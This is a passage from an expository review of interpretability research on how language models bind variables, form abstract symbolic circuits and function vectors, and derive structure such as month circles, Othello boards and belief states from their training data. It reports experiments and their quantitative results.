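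Names and values were also partly separate. Wu and colleagues found 10 directions that encoded the number and 26 that encoded the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. This resembles the separation between a binding ID and the content it marks.

However, the early shortcut remained. When the answer was on the first line, the final model still sent that number straight to the last token in the earliest layers, and the general mechanism overrode it only when the answer was elsewhere. A model with nearly perfect accuracy can therefore combine a general mechanism with a crude guess that accuracy tests alone wouldn't reveal. The account of the general mechanism is also incomplete. In programs with four steps, patching could not trace the number past the second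 assignment, although the model still got the answer right.

The experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to bind variables without a special component. But this transformer was trained only on programs that require variable binding, so language models may bind words differently.

### How similar is this to computer memory?

Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as addressable memory. In a computer, each memory location has an address and holds a value. A program can use the address to read the value without knowing in advance what it is, which is called dereferencing. In the transformer, binding IDs serve as addresses, the tokens' content serves as the values, and matching a query with a key serves as dereferencing. The best evidence for the comparison comes from the edits that swapped two people's IDs, because they changed the addresses without changing the values.

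An address can have two parts, like the row and column of a spreadsheet. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B texts with several facts about each person, such as where someone was born and where they live now. The vectors for the places formed a grid, with the order in which people were mentioned along one direction and the order of the relations along another. When they moved a city's vector across this grid, the model favoured that city most when its vector was in the cell that matched the question. The preference faded smoothly with distance from the cell's centre, so the cells are not as discrete as those of a spreadsheet.

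A larger difference is that a language model can't overwrite what it has stored, because the causal mask prevents later text from changing the vectors at earlier tokens. If a text says that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and someone then swaps the contents, "rabbit" keeps the vector it had before the swap.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) found that Gemma and Llama models mostly leave the original pairs in place and redirect the pointer when they reach the question. Asked about Box R, the model switches to the ID of Box S and retrieves the sock from its original position. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to get 89% of the answers right, compared with 34% for the same number of random heads. Shifting the ID in the queries of one group of these heads often redirected their attention to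 the other pair, and shifting the keys to match mostly cancelled the effect. In the Llama models, the keys mattered more and the cancellation failed.

A programmer could also swap two items by exchanging their pointers, but the program would then store the new pointers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for a stored, up-to-date record in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B after a series of changes to seven boxes. In CodeLlama, probes at the last token could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about. Probes for each object's location, regardless of which box the question was about, were right less than 30% of the time on objects that the text had mentioned. The models seemed to gather the information they needed only when the question appeared, although a failed probe can't prove that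 the record is missing.

The models handled deletion even more crudely. When told to remove an object from a box, they attached a tag that made the object less likely as an answer in general, not just for that box. Tang and colleagues used this to predict several kinds of mistake, which the models then made.

Wu and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, passed values along the chain at tokens before the request, so those steps couldn't depend on which variable the request would name. Tang and colleagues suspect that language models postpone the work partly because their prompts name every object explicitly, so the models have less need to keep a running record.

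Computer memory also differs from a model in that it holds every item equally well until it is full, while a model's recall declines gradually as pairs are added. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs it took for recall to fall halfway from its level with one pair to chance. For 29 open models with up to 12 billion weights, the number ranged from 3 to 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with older training methods and 16 for those with newer methods. Size alone didn't guarantee a higher number. In the Pythia family, it stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million weights to 12 billion.

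Finally, a language model, unlike a program with a stored value, may be able to use the same information for one question and not another. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The vectors at Bob's tokens contained both Bob's trait and Alice's, encoded in largely separate directions. Patching showed that the model used this second copy of Alice's information to answer who came after Alice, but to answer who is tall, it used the information at Alice's own tokens instead. In Lepori and colleagues' terms, the second copy was deployable for the first question and inert for the second.

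This limitation causes errors when a sentence forces two pairs onto one word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", "food" has to go with both people and both verbs. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at questions about such sentences, and much larger open models often got them wrong. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best and usually answered correctly. They may bind more flexibly, but we can't tell from their accuracy whether they store both pairs at "food" or avoid having to.

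## Do attention heads work on abstract variables?

To work out who loves pie, a model has to match one particular word with another. A rule like "the third item repeats the first" is more general because it applies to any items. Following it with unfamiliar items seems to require a variable, a placeholder that stays the same whatever value it holds. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that several language models have attention heads that convert tokens into such variables, predict the next variable and convert it back into a token.

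### A rule about arbitrary tokens

Their main task has two rules. Under ABA, the third item repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. A prompt gives two complete examples and an incomplete third one, as in this case (a slash marks a line break):

iac ^ ilege ^ iac / ptest ^ yi ^ ptest / ks ^ ixe ^

The right answer is "ks". Yang and colleagues drew the tokens at random and never reused them across examples in the same prompt, so the model can't rely on which tokens tend to occur together. Ordinary induction heads can't supply the answer either, because "ks" hasn't yet followed a "^". Psychologists had already used patterns like these to argue that people process symbols.

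Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of the prompts right. Copying one of the last two items at random would have given about 50%.

### The three stages

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves the prompt above like this:

1. In early layers, **symbol abstraction heads** work at the third item of each example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The head doesn't pass on the word it finds there, only its place in the example, which is first. This amounts to the variable A. In "ilege ^ iac ^ iac", the head would attend to the second item and produce B.
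2. In middle layers, **symbolic induction heads** work at the final "^". They attend to the third items of both examples, read A from each, and predict that A comes next here too.
3. In later layers, **retrieval heads** at the same position use A as a query. It matches the key of "ks", the A item of the last example, and the heads copy "ks" to the output.

In the last stage, the model dereferences A, using it as a pointer as in the lookback mechanism. This works only if the model has already bound A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that it does so with something like a binding ID.

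### Separating the variable from the token

Most of the evidence comes from patching. In an ordinary prompt, a head that carries A and a head that carries "ks" would both favour the same answer. The researchers therefore patched activations into the original prompt from two others. One followed ABB but had the same answer:

ilege ^ iac ^ iac / yi ^ ptest ^ ptest / ixe ^ ks ^

The other followed ABA but had "ks" and "ixe" the other way round in the last line, which made "ixe" the right answer.

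| Source of the patch | Answer if it carries a token | Answer if it carries a variable |
|---|---|---|
| Other rule, same answer | ks | ixe |
| Same rule, last two items swapped | ixe | ks |

The first patch is especially informative, because "ixe" isn't the right answer to either of the prompts involved. A copied answer couldn't produce it.

The researchers scored each patch by how far it moved the model from "ks" towards "ixe":

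score = [L′(ixe) − L′(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

L is a token's logit, the number the model assigns to it before the final softmax, and L′ is the logit after patching. A score of 1 means that patching multiplies the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by e, or about 2.7.

The patch from the other rule had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the final "^" in middle layers, while the patch with swapped items had one at the final "^" in later layers. Patching heads individually gave scores of at most about 0.5 for abstraction heads and 1 for the other two types, so no single head decides the answer.

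Almost any solution would show the early effect followed by the later one, because ABA and ABB first differ at the third item and information about the rule has to travel from there to the end of the prompt. The stage in between is better evidence for a variable, because the final position already reflects the rule but the heads there don't yet carry the token.

### Attention patterns, similarity and ablation

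The attention patterns matched the proposal. On average across 1,378 correctly answered prompts for each rule, abstraction heads attended from the third item to the first under ABA and to the second under ABB. Symbolic induction heads attended from the final "^" to the third items, and retrieval heads attended to whichever item the model should copy.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads' outputs represent variables or tokens. They wrote four prompts for each of 40 sets of tokens, so that the same token could stand for A in one prompt and B in another, and measured how similar the outputs were for every pair of prompts. A head's outputs should be similar whenever the variable is the same if the head represents variables, or whenever the token is the same if it represents tokens. The table gives the correlation between the measured similarities and each predicted pattern.

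| Outputs of | Variable pattern | Token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

In the retrieval heads, the queries followed the variable pattern (0.57) and the values followed the token pattern (0.55), as expected of heads that turn variables into tokens. The abstraction heads matched expectations less well. They are supposed to detect a repeated token, so their keys should represent tokens, but the keys followed the variable pattern (0.62) much more closely than the token pattern (0.22).

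Finally, the researchers ablated the heads of each type one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. The probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead ablated the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same drop. The task therefore depends on the heads they identified, although ablation can't show that those heads handle variables.

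### Do other models use the same circuit?

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching on 12 more models. The Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models had nearly perfect accuracy with ten examples and had all three types of head, in the same order. The four GPT-2 models did poorly. They had symbolic induction and retrieval heads but few or no abstraction heads.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, found the three stages in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, using the same patching method. Wessel wanted to know what the examples in a prompt contribute. Gemma got 99% of ABA prompts right with ten examples and only 17% with one, but even with one, largely the same heads were involved. Their patching scores grew up to eightfold as Wessel added examples.

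Wessel then copied the outputs of the circuit's heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with only one, and accuracy on ABA rose from 17% to 88%. Copying only the retrieval heads' outputs raised it to 67%, so the earlier stages also contributed.

The copied outputs even worked on a prompt of just two tokens with no examples. Patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads raised accuracy from 1% to 56% for ABA and from 8% to 73% for ABB. The model gave either answer to the same two tokens, depending on which rule the patch came from. The weights therefore already encoded both rules, and the examples only had to supply the activations that select one.

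But a transformer can do this task in another way. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on it from scratch. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the other two types, and applied the rule by rotating vectors in the residual stream. Webb also worked on the original study.

### Function vectors

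Despite their name, symbolic induction heads are mostly not induction heads. Across all the heads in Llama-3.1 70B, the score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.11 with a standard test for ordinary induction heads. Its correlation with a test for heads that produce function vectors was 0.86. (The first version of the paper gave 0.13 and 0.82.)

A function vector is a vector that makes a model perform a task without being given any examples of it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, constructed them in three steps:

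1. They gave a model many prompts with examples of one task, such as "hot, cold; big, small; clean, …", and recorded each head's average output at the last token.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer illustrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from the first step and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
3. They chose the heads with the largest rises, averaged over many tasks, and added up those heads' average outputs for the task in question. The sum is the function vector.

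Todd and colleagues built function vectors from ten of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. When they added these vectors about a third of the way through the network, its average accuracy on six tasks with no examples in the prompt rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer when given ten examples.

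Function vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J continued "When I think of x, I usually" with the opposite of x 61% of the time, compared with 0% without it. Adding a function vector in the last layers had little effect, which suggests the vector triggers later computation rather than supplying the answer directly.

For the ABA task, a function vector would mean something like "the next item is A". Wessel tested whether it can replace the output of the symbolic induction heads. Adding the ABA vector to Gemma at 25 times its normal size, again with no examples, raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Accuracy was only 13% with the retrieval heads disabled, but 65% with the symbolic induction heads disabled. For ABB, disabling the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace the second stage, but the model still needs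 the third to find the token.

### How abstract are the variables?

The variables in Llama-3.1 70B keep traces of particular tokens. The outputs of the abstraction and symbolic induction heads were somewhat more similar when the prompts shared tokens, even when the variables differed. In the first version of their paper, Yang and colleagues concluded that the model probably only approximates the three-stage design. They suggested that these traces might help explain why the content of an argument affects how well models reason about it.

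The later version adds a probe whose results complicate this conclusion. Yang and colleagues trained it to tell A from B in the heads' outputs, then tested it on prompts with entirely different tokens. It was right 98.6% of the time for abstraction heads and 98.1% for symbolic induction heads. So part of each output represents the variable in the same way for different tokens, and the output also contains information about the tokens themselves.

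Wessel's experiments can show whether the rest of the model ignores the information about tokens, which a probe can't. Some of them patched the symbolic induction heads from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA prompts with one example reached 83% whether or not the tokens matched. Patches with different tokens had only 69% of the effect of matching ones in Gemma, and 52% in Qwen. Some models therefore come closer than others to using a pure variable.

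However, all these prompts had the same layout. An abstract variable should also stay the same when the format changes, and function vectors often don't. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations, such as opposites and plurals, in four Llama and Qwen models. For the same relation, the vector from open-ended questions was nearly perpendicular to the one from multiple-choice questions.

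The vectors' effects depended on the prompts they came from. Opiełka and colleagues added vectors for "opposite" to Llama-3.1 70B at the word "salty". The vector from English open-ended prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mainly raised that of an opening bracket.

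Opiełka and colleagues also searched for heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation in every format. In each model, the top ten of these heads included at most one of the top ten function-vector heads. Adding up the outputs of the format-independent heads gave vectors that promoted "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. But when the format stayed the same, these vectors generally affected the models' answers less than function vectors did.

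So a head can drive a model's answers without representing the task abstractly. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) similarly notes that an intervention can work, including on new data, without showing that a representation is invariant. Symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors, so the variables in the ABA task may be independent of the tokens but still depend on the prompt's layout. Opiełka and colleagues didn't test ABA and ABB, so this is still unknown.

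### From two rules to reasoning in general

Of the five conditions for a symbolic representation, the circuit best meets the one that variables can take any value, because it works on random tokens. It also has an operation that responds to structure, since the same heads handle any tokens arranged in the same way. How independent roles are of their fillers varies between models. With only two variables, it is harder to judge whether the circuit uses discrete, reusable units, and the task hardly tests whether complex representations consist of parts. Griffiths and colleagues, a group that also includes Webb, regard symbols mainly as a description of the task, but accept that circuits like this can be interpreted as a form of symbol processing.

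The main weakness is that the task requires so little. ABA means "copy the first item" and ABB means "copy the second", so the examples need to provide only one bit of information. Wessel compares the task to a table with three columns and a copying operation. Because A is always in the first position and B is always in the second, it is hard to tell a variable from a position. A position is still abstract, but it is a limited kind of variable.

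In another test that supports this conclusion, Yang and colleagues used rules with four items, such as ABCB and ABCC. They found that the queries and keys of symbolic induction heads mainly encode an item's position within its example, rather than the variable before it. These heads seem to find the right position in an example and read the variable there.

The researchers also tried two richer tasks on Llama-3.1 70B. One used letter strings, where "i j k" becomes "i j l" and the model has to change "w x y" in the same way. The other used pairs of words that were either synonyms or opposites. Using patching, they again found early, middle and late groups of heads. In the letter task, the heads appeared to fetch a letter from the last example, and MLPs in later layers then moved it one step along the alphabet.

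The groups often consisted of different heads, though. The table shows how strongly heads' scores for one relation correlated with their scores for the other relation in the same task.

| Type of head | ABA and ABB | Letter strings | Synonyms and opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

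The negative figure means that heads that scored high for synonyms tended to score low for opposites. A general mechanism for variables should use the same heads for both, as a Python interpreter uses the same code to run different programs. The model instead seems to reuse a sequence of stages, with partly separate heads for different relations. The variables are also less clear in the word task, where the patched heads may simply represent "synonym" or "opposite".

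Models can learn other mechanisms for other tasks. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained transformers on algebra problems whose tokens were variables that changed meaning from one sequence to the next. The models were nearly perfect, even on algebraic systems not in their training data. They relied on three strategies specific to algebra: copying an answer when only the order of the two inputs had changed, recognising the element that leaves others unchanged (like zero in addition), and ruling out answers by keeping track of which elements belong together.

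This is further evidence that transformers can learn to work with variables, but it is also evidence against a single circuit for abstract reasoning. The ABA circuit also doesn't show that a model can combine rules or apply one rule to the result of another. In all of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a variable stands for a single token, letter or word, whereas P in "from P and Q, infer P" can stand for an expression with parts of its own.

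## Does the structure come from the data or from attention?

The circuit for ABA and ABB consists of attention heads, but training shapes those heads from random initial weights, so a model's symbolic structure may come from the data as well as from attention. Knowing how much structure a network can learn from text without attention helps separate the two influences.

### What word counts can produce

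Word2vec, the 2013 program behind the "king" and "queen" analogies, has no attention. It learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. It learns them by distinguishing real pairs of nearby words from random pairs.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this training produces. Their answer uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

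PMI(w, c) = ln [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))]

Suppose "snow" has a probability of 0.01 and "winter" 0.02. If the words occurred independently, a pair of neighbouring words would be "snow" and "winter" with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If the actual probability is 0.001, the pair is five times as common as it would be by chance, and its PMI is ln 5 ≈ 1.6.

Levy and Goldberg proved that if the vectors have enough dimensions, word2vec's training is at its optimum when

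w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k

Here k is the number of random pairs per real pair. With k = 5, "snow" and "winter" come up as a random pair as often as they do in real text, because 5 × 0.0002 = 0.001. The program's best estimate is therefore a 50% chance that the pair is real, which corresponds to a dot product of 0. The formula gives the same value, ln 5 − ln 5 = 0. So word2vec implicitly factorises a table of PMI values, meaning it finds vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. The match is approximate because real word vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, and training makes it closest for frequent pairs.

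A table of word associations can also produce a shape. Suppose each season has an association of 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons next to it and 0 with the opposite one. These vectors reproduce every value as a dot product:

| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

The first entry is the same for every season, and the other two place the seasons evenly around a circle in calendar order. The circle appears because the association between two seasons depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

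Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved a general version of this for word-embedding models. They found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them, and showed that this forces the months' vectors into a circle. For sequences that don't wrap around, such as historical years, the theory predicts a rippled curve. It also explains why a linear probe can recover the coordinates of cities. The predicted curves closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models.

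Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence in which two months occurred together. The circle survived in vectors with a moderate number of dimensions, even though the text no longer directly showed that April is close to May. Their explanation is that the time of year affects how often many other words appear. If "snow" is common near "January" and "February" and rare near "July", it helps place all three months on the circle.

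*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends this account to hierarchies of concepts. So the circles and hierarchies that researchers find in language models may not need attention to form.

These proofs cover word embeddings, however. For language models, the evidence is that the shapes match. A table of word pairs that ignores order also can't distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats", just as a plain sum of word vectors can't.

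### Is attention a table of word counts?

Perhaps attention mostly learns which words occur together. Vanni, Longrée and Mayaffre (2026), in *Decoding Self-Attention*, trained tiny transformers with two attention heads on Emmanuel Macron's speeches, Cicero's works and Shakespeare's plays. For each pair of words, they added up the attention in both directions over the whole training corpus. They then compared these totals with how often the two words occurred near each other.

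For the 300 most frequent words in each corpus, the correlation ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the language and how close together the words had to be. Vanni and colleagues suggest that word counts could replace some of the attention a transformer has to learn.

But summing attention over every occurrence of a pair makes a high correlation with co-occurrence counts almost inevitable. Even if a head ignored content and spread its attention evenly, a pair that occurred together 1,000 times would receive about 100 times as much total attention as a pair that occurred together 10 times. A comparison with untrained models would have shown how much of the correlation comes from this summing.

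In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested more directly whether word counts can replace attention. For each head, they made a fixed table of the average attention that each kind of token gives to every other kind. They used this table to predict how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer, then did the same with a table of word co-occurrences. The scores below are cosine similarities between the predicted and actual vectors, averaged over layers, where 1 means the same direction.

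| Source of the prediction | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Word co-occurrences | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Each token by itself, without context | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much, but not all, of the effect of average attention. The last row suggests that "much" is too generous. Most of the similarity was there without any context, and word co-occurrences improved it only about a third as much as average attention did in GPT-2, and about a quarter as much in Gemma.

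Even average attention leaves out whatever is specific to one text. To find out when in training this starts to matter, Adler and colleagues took Pythia models from different stages and, for the 1,000 most common tokens, replaced the heads' results with estimates based on corpus averages. These estimates depend on which tokens are in the text but not on their order.

For roughly the first 100 training steps, the replacement made almost no difference, even though the models' average penalty per token fell by more than 3. Each kind of token then received attention roughly in proportion to how often it appeared, as in an untrained model. After about step 128, the replacement began to make predictions worse, and the damage grew quickly as induction heads formed. This happened at the same point in models with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion weights, which suggests the amount of training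 data determines the timing.

By the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with averaged attention they all predicted it about equally badly. Word statistics therefore describe attention well early in training, before attention accounts for most of the difference between good and poor models.

### The board behind the moves

Text can also reflect a process it never describes. For example, a record of a board game may list only the moves, but those moves depend on the rules and the state of the board.

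In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built OthelloGPT to test whether a transformer would recover such a process. Each move in Othello must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which turns the trapped discs to the player's colour. They trained the eight-layer model on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "C4".

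In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games. When Li and colleagues removed all games with one particular opening move, out of four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A small neural network trained as a probe recovered the board from the model's vectors, with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model can't have learned what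 to do on those boards from examples of them.

Linear probes had failed on this task, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the labels were the problem. The earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the model represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. Because the players take turns, a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next, so no single direction can stand for "black" throughout the game. With the new labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer. Adding one direction to the model's vectors was enough to change a disc's owner, with an average of 0.10 errors.

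However, the model probably combines its internal board with shortcuts when predicting moves. In the second half of the game, it often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board still affected the model's predictions in these positions, which suggests it was using the board as well.

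In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and Llama 2, on Othello and report that the models also recovered the layout of the board. But all seven are transformers, so the result can't show whether attention was necessary.

### The shape of uncertainty

A text often doesn't fully determine the state of the process that produced it. The best a model can do is keep track of how likely each state is. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers do this, using data from hidden Markov models. These are simple machines that produce a token each time they move from one hidden state to another.

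One example produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts with no information should give each of the three states a probability of 1/3. The table shows how these probabilities change if the first two digits are both 1.

| Digits so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

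After the first 1, the next digit is twice as likely to be the random one as the fixed 0, because the digit before the random one is always 1, while the digit before the fixed 0 is random and is 1 only half the time. If the next digit is also 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random digit.

Each row of probabilities is a belief state, and with three hidden states it corresponds to a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on tokens from Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64-dimensional vectors onto the triangle. The fractal appeared, even when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression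 couldn't have created the pattern by itself.

Another process, Random-Random-XOR, produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. No pair of tokens is correlated, so pairwise co-occurrence counts would not reveal this structure. The transformer still represented the belief states, although Shai and colleagues had to combine the vectors from all layers to recover them.

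Some of these belief states lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones, and the model represented them differently. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So training a model to predict the next token can lead it to represent information about later tokens. Like other probing results, this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

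Neither structure has to be symbolic. A belief state is a point in a continuous space, and a model can update it by gradually shifting probabilities, without fillers, roles or variables. The board in OthelloGPT is closer to symbolic because each square has one of three discrete states. But a model could represent each square with its own set of on/off features and work out legal moves with a separate mechanism for each square. The edits show that the model uses the board, but a model built this way could use it too. A model can therefore recover the process behind its data in considerable detail without treating it as a symbol system.

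### Changing how varied the data are

These experiments also don't separate the effects of data and attention. Li and Webb tried to separate them by varying both, using the ABA and ABB rules. Each prompt had one complete example and the first two items of another, such as "iac ilege iac ks ixe", where the right answer is "ks". Their standard model was a transformer the size of GPT-2 Small, trained only on this task.

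Accuracy can't show whether a model has a variable, so Li and Webb measured a flip rate:

1. They average the model's vectors at the third token over 1,000 prompts that follow ABA, and again over 1,000 that follow ABB. Both sets use the same tokens, so the difference between the averages reflects the rule.
2. In a new ABA prompt, they subtract the ABA average at the third token and add the ABB average, at every layer. For an ABB prompt, they do the reverse.
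3. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts for which the model then gives the answer that the other rule requires.

A high flip rate means that the model represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are, and this representation controls its answer. The flip rate increased with the variety of the training data.

| What varied | Less varied data | More varied data |
|---|---|---|
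| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Tokens that only ever fill one role | All: near 0% | None: 98% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 tokens: 0% | 500 tokens: close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | Two: 5% | Ten: 95% |

The first row is the least surprising. Models trained on very few examples memorised them and failed on new ones, so they had no general rule to flip.

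The second row is more informative. When every token filled only one role in training, half always stood for A and half for B, so a model could succeed by learning which tokens belonged to which group. As more tokens were tied to one role, accuracy on ordinary test prompts stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near zero. Li and Webb also tested models trained on fully tied tokens by swapping the two groups. Models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, while those with larger vocabularies still succeeded, perhaps because one rule is easier to learn than thousands of separate associations.

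The effect of vocabulary size depended partly on how long the models were trained. With 50 and 100 tokens, the flip rate was low when the models first reached 95% accuracy, but it rose sharply when training continued long after that. These models began with a shortcut and developed a more general mechanism later, like Wu and colleagues' transformer, which predicted answers from the first line of a program before it learned to follow assignments.

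Model size mattered too. With 50 tokens, the standard model had a flip rate of 0% when it first became accurate. A two-layer model with about half a million weights, less than a hundredth of the size, took longer to become accurate but had a flip rate of 96% when it did. Li and Webb think the smaller model lacked the capacity for the shortcut. They conclude that symbolic mechanisms come mainly from data diversity, not architecture, but this comparison used the same kind of data and changed only the network.

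### Removing attention

Li and Webb also tested transformers without certain features that seem useful for symbols, using a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. One version had separate MLP weights for each position, so it couldn't apply everything it learned at one position to the others. Another used the same vector as query, key and value. Both had flip rates of 100%. A third, which computed attention scores with a small neural network instead of a dot product, reached about 90%.

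Finally, they removed attention. They joined the vectors for all the tokens into one long vector and passed it through a plain MLP with four hidden layers. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. The rate was lower when more tokens were tied to one role, much as it was for the transformer. But the MLP needed about 40,000 training steps to reach its maximum accuracy, twice as many as the transformer.

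The results were similar on a task like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". Here Li and Webb swapped binding IDs instead of rules. The flip rate was 100% for both the transformer and an MLP trained on varied data. In the transformer, it fell to 44% when every token had a fixed role, and to 23% when the vocabulary had only five tokens.

On these tasks, attention made learning faster, but an ordinary network learned to do the same thing without it. This is the best evidence so far that attention isn't necessary for an abstract representation of a rule or a binding.

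However, the MLP has no separate vector for each token, so Li and Webb had to add the difference between the rules to its entire hidden vector at every layer. A flip therefore shows that the MLP represents the choice between two rules independently of the tokens, but not that it turned the third token into a variable, as a symbol abstraction head does. Li and Webb say it is still an open question how the MLP implements the rule.

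The prompts also had a fixed length and layout, which suits a plain MLP. An MLP has separate weights for each input position, so learning to detect that the third item repeats the first doesn't help it detect the same pattern twenty words later. A transformer can apply the same attention head anywhere in a text of almost any length. Attention could therefore matter much more for ordinary language than it did for five-token prompts.

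Even the transformers developed only symbol abstraction heads, the first of the three types found in large language models. Li and Webb suspect that the other two need a greater variety of rules to develop, and perhaps more uncertainty about which rule applies. They acknowledge that findings from small models trained on one task may not generalize well to models trained on a mixture of ordinary text, code and other data.

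### Did people put the symbols there?

Symbolic structure in language models may come from the people who wrote the data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a network that learns to predict sentences, programs and proofs has to approximate the symbolic systems that produced them. They say this training seems critical to the symbol-like behaviour of modern networks. They also note that language models get more practice with symbols after their initial training, for instance when a program checks their reasoning.

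Li and Webb's results support part of this, because whether identical transformers developed an abstract rule depended on their training data. But the results also show that a symbolic source isn't enough. The same symbolic rules, ABA and ABB, generated the data in both the least and the most varied conditions, but a shortcut worked in only some conditions. This suggests that a network learns a symbolic rule when the data make it hard to do well in any other way.

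Whether a symbolic source is necessary is much harder to test. Some structure clearly doesn't need one, such as the circle of months, which no rule of grammar requires and which seems to reflect the seasons and what people write about in each. But a circle isn't a symbol system, so this example doesn't show whether symbolic structure needs a symbolic source. Griffiths and colleagues note that networks trained on as much language as a child hears, or on video from a head-mounted camera, don't yet have strong symbolic abilities. Those networks had far less data than a large language model, so the lack of code and mathematics may not be the reason. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether networks need extensive experience with symbolic systems or could acquire these abilities in another way.

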